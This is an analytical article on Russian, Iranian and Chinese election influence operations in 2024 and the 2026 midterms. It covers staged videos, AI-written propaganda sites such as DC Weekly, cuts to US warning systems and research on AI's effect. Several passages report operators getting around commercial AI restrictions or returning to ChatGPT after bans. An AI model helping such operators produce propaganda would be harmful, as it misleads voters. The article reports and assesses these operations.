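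The statement gave readers no evidence they could check, but an outside researcher had reached the same conclusion. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks Russian disinformation, wrote on X on October 31 that the video had hallmarks of a Russian operation known as Storm-1516. He later told PolitiFact that his team recognizes the operation by its themes, production style and the accounts that spread its work (Tuquero, 2024, *Video shows Haitians who claim they're voting for Harris*). One account that had shared this video belonged to a man in Massachusetts whom the operation had used before.

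By Friday, copies of the first video had already spread widely, so there was little worry about amplifying it. The agencies were more careful about another Russian video that they exposed in the same statement, saying only that it accused someone associated with the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an American entertainer. That was enough for people who had seen the video to recognize it, without telling others much about the smear.

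Raffensperger said the Georgia video was likely "foreign interference", while the agencies titled their statement "Russian Election Influence Efforts". "Influence" was the better word by the agencies' definitions, because the video was a lie about voting but did not stop anyone from casting a ballot or change how officials counted ballots.

### The Bucks County ballots, and whether either video used AI

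The video that the agencies had attributed a week earlier was about Bucks County, Pennsylvania. It appeared on Thursday, October 24, and showed a worker's hands opening mail ballots and tearing up the ones for Trump. Goldin, Catalini and Swenson (2024) reported that members of the public flagged it and that local officials and police debunked it within three hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted one piece of physical evidence they had, which was that the envelopes were the wrong color. On Friday ODNI (2024), again with the FBI and CISA, said that Russian actors had made and amplified the video.

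Neither joint statement mentions AI. Tuquero asked two digital forensics specialists whether the Georgia video involved AI. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found no sign of AI generation or manipulation and thought the video was "simply staged". He said that at full resolution the speaker's eyes move back and forth as if reading a script. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo agreed that the video showed no significant marks of a deepfake. Linvill thought the people on screen were probably West African immigrants the operation had recruited in St. Petersburg.

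The evidence on the Bucks County video, which could have been made without AI, is thinner because it comes from the props and the performer, not from forensic analysis. The county's election board said the envelope and other materials were clearly not its own. *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed*, an Associated Press report carried by WHYY, called the video staged. Linvill thought the performer's accent sounded West African.

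The Georgia and Bucks County videos were therefore very probably staged. The people behind them could still have used AI to draft a script or write promotional posts, which nobody could detect from the footage. But the videos were effective because they used hired actors and their makers understood what some voters already feared. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*, they received hundreds of thousands of views on X.

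### Cutting back the warning system

The agencies have since cut back much of this work. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the FBI closed its Foreign Influence Task Force early in Trump's second term. The task force had shared information with state officials and social media companies. In 2025 Gabbard scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved its work to other parts of ODNI. CISA lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its staff, and gave local election officials less training and security help.

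Gabbard made the change to the Center as part of a larger reorganization of ODNI. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reports that Republicans backed it because they believed the Center's work against foreign disinformation had suppressed conservatives' free speech. The public warnings of 2024 do little to support that belief. Federal agencies did not ask anyone to remove anything in their statements about the two videos, though Raffensperger, a Republican, did. The argument is stronger against the agencies' private contacts with social media companies, but that was a reason to tighten the procedures the committee had asked to see in its 2024 bill.

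On January 29, 2026, Warner and Himes, the top Democrats on the intelligence committees, wrote to Gabbard after she was present at an FBI search of an election office in Fulton County, Georgia. *Top Intelligence Committee Democrats Demand Answers on Gabbard's Presence in Fulton County* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) summarizes their letter, which accused her of dismantling the Center and "paralyzing" intelligence work on foreign plans for future elections. They asked her to brief both committees immediately. Gabbard later testified that she had attended as an observer at the president's request.

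Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who had complained in 2024 about the FBI's scripted briefers, now chaired the House committee. He told The Record that Gabbard's presence showed that officials were paying closer attention to foreign adversaries, and said foreign governments could have "significant influence" on a race for a House seat or a state office. ODNI had named two officials to share the job of Election Threats Executive, and they assured the committees' aides that the notification framework would stay in force. A spokesperson for Gabbard said ODNI was briefing Congress as robustly as in past election years.

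The committee's Democrats gave a different account on July 2, when Gabbard had left and William Pulte was acting director. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that ODNI had given the committee a single staff-level briefing on threats to the 2026 midterms. They said a report on those threats, legally due 180 days before the election, on May 7, had not arrived, and they asked for monthly briefings. They had an obvious interest in embarrassing the administration, but a missed deadline and a count of briefings would be easy to disprove if false, unlike the vague description "robust."

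In a second letter, on July 16, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) objected to Trump's reported plan to declassify intelligence about the 2020 election, and said the midterm report was nearly two months late. They reminded Ratcliffe, one of the letter's four recipients and by then director of the CIA, of the same duty to inform that Schiff had pressed on him in 2020. Eleven Democrats and no Republicans signed each letter.

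The committee's access had improved by October. Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that Congress received a classified assessment of the midterm threat in the middle of the month and that Crawford arranged a further briefing. Himes and Warner credited Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, with giving them better access, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*. Himes also thought the closed briefings would help him respond if Trump made an unfounded claim of foreign meddling on Election Day, because he could say on television that nobody had briefed him on anything to support it.

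The system for warning election officials was in worse condition. Earlier in the year, Warner had asked how the intelligence agencies' discoveries would reach local officials after the cuts to CISA. In mid-October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening as AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread. Two days before the midterms, CNN reported, after interviewing nearly a dozen election security experts, that the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were "at their weakest since the 2016 vote" (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). A county that faced a video like the Bucks County one could still have debunked it alone, but might have waited longer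 to learn who made it.

### The unpublished assessment of 2024

An executive order gives ODNI 45 days after each federal election to assess what foreign governments did, as the Foreign Malign Influence Center explained in its October 2024 primer. The 2024 deadline was December 20. A separate law requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish as much of the assessment as possible without exposing sources and methods.

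The agencies wrote a report titled "Foreign Threats to the 2024 US Election," dated January 21, 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, according to the July 2 letter from House Intelligence Committee Democrats. The Democrats said the law allowed 60 days for publication, and that ODNI had still not released even a redacted version almost 20 months after the vote.

ODNI's earlier election assessments were also late. It released its assessment of the 2020 election in March 2021, over four months after the vote, and its assessment of the 2022 midterms more than 13 months after the vote (ODNI 2023). By July 2026, the 2024 assessment had been delayed longer than either.

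The committee has probably seen the classified version, since its Democrats knew the title and date and complained only that the public could not read it. When the committee received it and what members thought of it are not public. The September 23 update, which ODNI issued six weeks before the vote, remains the agencies' most detailed public account of how Russia, Iran and China used AI in the election.

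## Judging how much generative AI changed the threat

In its September 23 update, ODNI judged that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations, but that the intelligence community had not so far seen it "revolutionize" them. ODNI did not say what would count as revolutionizing them, so outsiders have no threshold for checking the claim. ODNI also named the conditions the danger depended on, which are easier to test.

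### What the danger depended on

ODNI said the risk depended on whether foreign actors could get past the restrictions in many AI tools without detection, develop sophisticated models of their own, and target and spread the content strategically. The restrictions make commercial chatbots and image generators refuse certain requests, such as requests for a fake photograph of a candidate. Companies also look for suspicious accounts and ban them. Foreign actors with their own models avoid both the restrictions and the bans.

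A foreign actor generally needs only one of the first two abilities, using ChatGPT unnoticed or building a good model, but either way it still has to get the output in front of voters.

A senior ODNI official told reporters that foreign actors were "behind in each of these three areas", according to CyberScoop's *Adversaries’ generative AI use isn’t fooling the masses*. Officials gave little explanation beyond saying that the AI content was less believable than people might expect and that detection software could often identify it. This is only partly reassuring, because the agencies could judge only the fakes they had found, and they might well have missed any that fooled the software.

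### A video, some articles and a news anchor

In the hit-and-run video, an actor claimed that Harris had struck her with a car in 2011 and left her paralyzed. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) attributes the video to Storm-1516, the operation that Linvill later connected to the Georgia video. The operation published it through a days-old website posing as a San Francisco news outlet. X accounts with as many as half a million followers spread it, and posts containing it drew 7 million views on X alone, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. Fortune (2024) noted that Russia's covert posts had gained little traction in the preceding months, but that outraged Americans unwittingly shared some of the new fakes.

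ODNI officials said the video did not use AI, so restrictions on AI tools did not hinder Storm-1516, and it did not need its own model. It still had to target and spread the video, and it clearly did both. The official said foreign actors were behind in targeting and spreading AI content, but an operation that can reach millions of viewers with a staged video can presumably use the same accounts to spread a deepfake.

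ODNI did not name the operation behind Iran's AI-written articles, but its description closely matches one that OpenAI exposed in August. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), operators used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative, and to write short comments in English and Spanish, sometimes by rewording other people's posts. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) adds that the articles were typically 700 to 900 words long. Most of the social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign of people sharing the articles on social media.

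The Iranians had evidently got useful work out of a commercial tool, but they lacked readers. OpenAI found their accounts with the help of information Microsoft had published about the websites. One user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's.

China's AI-generated news anchors are harder to judge, because ODNI did not say which tools produced them or how many people watched. Microsoft's September report describes a different Chinese operation, Storm-1852, that increased its reach. Its operators posted short videos, replied to other users and ran polls. Within four to five hours of the first attempt to assassinate Trump, they posted clips edited from news footage. Microsoft attributes the increased reach to this hands-on approach and does not mention AI in its account of the group.

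### Output, cost, audience and effect

People who disagree about whether AI mattered in 2024 are often talking about different things. They may mean how much content foreign operators made, what it cost them, how many people saw it, or whether it changed anyone's beliefs or vote.

At the height of Russia's 2016 campaign, 400 people at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups. They reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. These figures give a fair idea of the campaign's output, labor and audience, but researchers still disagree about its effect. The campaign also reached this audience years before generative AI came into wide use.

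In 2024 ODNI publicly compared countries only by how much AI-generated content they produced. It ranked Russia first but gave no count. The word "accelerate" implies that operators saved time, but ODNI did not estimate how much, and it published no figures on how many people saw the content. The agencies may have had such numbers and kept them classified.

CyberScoop reports that officials declined to discuss the scope or impact of the operations, partly because the analysis would require them to monitor social media activity that the First Amendment protects. Haines had already said in March that the impact was hard to identify. The First Amendment concern is a good reason not to investigate which Americans changed their minds, but a weaker reason for saying so little about audience size. X shows view counts publicly, and the press had already reported 7 million views for the hit-and-run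 video.

ODNI's assessment is therefore best read as describing how foreign governments operated, not as a finding that AI content had little effect on Americans.

### A fake newspaper before and after AI

Some of the best public evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, one of the fake newspapers on Himes's poster. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, 2025), a study in PNAS Nexus, compared the site's work before and after it adopted AI, using a nearly complete record of its articles.

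Until September 20, 2023, the operators mostly copied articles word for word from sites such as The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing outlet, and the Russian state broadcaster RT, replacing the source's name with their own. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers confirmed the change from some of the model's notes, which the operators had carelessly published. According to one note, the article favored Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats and Biden negatively, as instructed. A Russian-linked site was therefore using a leading American company's model to produce slanted propaganda a year before the ODNI official said foreign actors were lagging behind. Either the restrictions did not cover such requests or the operators had got around them.

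The study covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of more than 90 a day. After the site switched to generative AI, its daily output was 2.4 times as high as in the busier part of the earlier period. The comparison excludes the two months before the switch because the site had slowed down then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase. After the switch, the articles also covered a wider mix of topics, and the operators used AI to score possible source articles by importance.

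To test persuasion, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed American adults, 880 of whom they included in the analysis. Participants read an article and rated their agreement with its main claim on a five-point scale. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore allowed the operators to publish far more propaganda without making it more persuasive or noticeably less persuasive.

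The researchers could not rule out that something else changed at DC Weekly at the same time, such as its staffing, and they did not know what the articles cost to produce. The study also did not measure readership. Its participants read the articles because the researchers asked them to, and agreeing with an article just after reading it does not show that it would change a person's vote.

Most of the AI-written articles probably served to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper. Its operators used that appearance to lend credibility to more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated the yacht story.

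This makes it harder to sort foreign propaganda into "AI" and "not AI". The hit-and-run video was staged without AI and first appeared on a fake news site. If AI wrote the site's other articles, which Microsoft does not report, it helped the video look credible.

### What the companies saw

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had data that outside researchers lacked, and all three reported small effects. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes four networks that used the company's models that year to produce at least some content about elections in various countries. OpenAI placed all four in Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which rates covert influence operations from one to six by how far they spread. Category Two operations may post on several platforms, but there is little evidence that real people pick up their content. The case study in the report with the greatest social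 media reach was a hoax about someone using AI.

These are findings about audiences, so they are more useful here than another count of fakes. But OpenAI could not report on operations that used someone else's models or that it had failed to detect.

Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all misinformation rated by fact-checkers during major elections in the United States and elsewhere. He also said covert networks had made only "incremental" gains in productivity and content generation from AI.

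The 1% figure counts items rather than views, and covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine. It also largely omits the Russian videos about the American election, which Clegg said appeared on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps. Meta had an interest in the result because it ran the platforms and offered AI tools. There was demand for AI images of leading American politicians, since Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for them in the month before the vote.

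In April, Microsoft reported in *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start* that audiences were more likely to share simple forgeries, such as a false story carrying a real news agency's logo, than elaborate deepfakes of politicians. By August, Microsoft had seen nearly all the foreign actors it tracked try AI content, but many had gone back to older methods that had worked. Because operators have an incentive to use what works, many operators' return to older methods is better evidence than a company's opinion of the technology. It also supports ODNI's judgment as of that summer.

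### Unimportant or unmeasured

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, makes the fullest case that AI mattered little. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. One supposed AI video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor.

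Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the hard part of an influence operation is distribution, which AI does not make easier. They also argue that people seek out false stories that fit what they already believe, so additional fakes compete for the same audience, most of whom have already made up their minds.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, concluded for similar reasons that AI had not swayed election results in 2024. AI produced little misleading content compared with other sources, such as politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. The institute's researchers found more viral AI disinformation in the United States than in the other elections they studied, though the amount was "still relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that reviewed the study. DIGIT, a technology news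 site, reports that the researchers found no evidence of a measurable impact on the American result.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because researchers had little data to measure AI's impact. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, tried to build a comprehensive archive of AI in political communications and found 71 examples. Meta and Google labeled some political ads as digitally created but left the label out of their downloadable data, so research assistants had to look through the ads by hand. Brennen and colleagues accept that the worst predictions did not come true but think it is premature to declare that AI hardly mattered.

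They are right that a database of 78 cases is weak evidence of the total amount of AI content. Such collections mostly contain fakes that somebody noticed, so they could easily miss thousands of dull AI-written articles on a site like DC Weekly. The cost argument also works best for a single fake. PolitiFact reports that a magician spent 20 minutes and $1 making the fake Biden robocall that reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024. A government would hardly notice paying a few hundred dollars instead of $1 for one fake, but it would notice the difference if it wanted 90 articles a day.

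Where anyone measured the audience for foreign AI content in 2024, it was usually small, and the Russian fakes that drew millions of views used actors. The lack of more data isn't evidence of a large hidden effect. Better ad labels would not show whether there was one, since a covert Russian operator is unlikely to admit to using AI.

Generative AI could also affect voters without changing whom they vote for. One researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and reinforcing false views of candidates. This is compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's point that such content mostly reaches people who already agree with it, because someone who already dislikes a candidate can come to dislike them more or become more likely to vote.

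### The verdict two years later

Since 2024, the obstacles to making AI propaganda have begun to look weaker. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the Iranian operation it had banned returned to ChatGPT and used Persian prompts to generate batches of comments in English and Spanish. A ban evidently delays an operator and removes its accounts, but doesn't keep it out permanently. Wack and colleagues want research on preventing propagandists from using open-source models, which people can run on their own computers without a company monitoring their use. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, warned in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was making it far easier for China to produce believable, engaging content, long a weakness of its operations abroad.

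AI may also be getting better at persuasion. Science and Nature published experiments on the subject in 2025. According to a King's College London commentary on persuasion research, training a model specifically to persuade and prompting it to fill its arguments with information are especially strong techniques, and influence operators could use both. If they did, the DC Weekly result, in which AI text only matched what the site had copied before, could soon be out of date. But foreign operators would still have to find people willing to pay attention, unlike experimenters, who recruit their participants.

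Russian operators used deepfakes heavily before the 2026 midterms. In September, The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) described 16 videos with CNN's logo in which fake celebrities called Democrats criminals and pedophiles and urged people not to vote for them. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) reported that the clips impersonated Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher, among others, and that some promoted a hashtag campaign against Democrats.

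Some of the clips seemed hugely popular. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they could reach 200,000 views in an hour, after which the count stopped rising. They drew almost no likes or reposts because bots had supplied much of the apparent audience. View counts are therefore not a reliable measure of how many people watched. The hit-and-run video's 7 million views are more credible because Americans with real followings were visibly sharing it, but nobody has published how many of those views came from people.

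Storm-1516 produced a separate set of videos. On October 20, clips falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault appeared on X, and one post passed 1.3 million views, according to Meduza's summary of an NBC News report. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that videos attacking two Democratic Senate candidates misused the names and photographs of real people. In 2024, Storm-1516 hired an actor to accuse Harris.

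On October 21, Himes and Warner told reporters about a classified briefing on Russia's campaign. A Reuters report published by KSL, *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, quotes Himes calling Moscow's conduct "the same old, same old". Warner mentioned fake AI advertisements against Talarico and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, but cited news reports as his source. Meduza, citing Politico, says the classified report itself described Russia using AI tools to spread disinformation.

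Both men said secrecy limited what they could reveal, and neither said how many Americans had seen the content or whether it had changed any minds. Their account fits ODNI's 2024 assessment in describing a familiar campaign that was using newer tools. The reporting on the deepfakes shows that Storm-1516 had changed how it made its videos, but does not measure their effect on voters.
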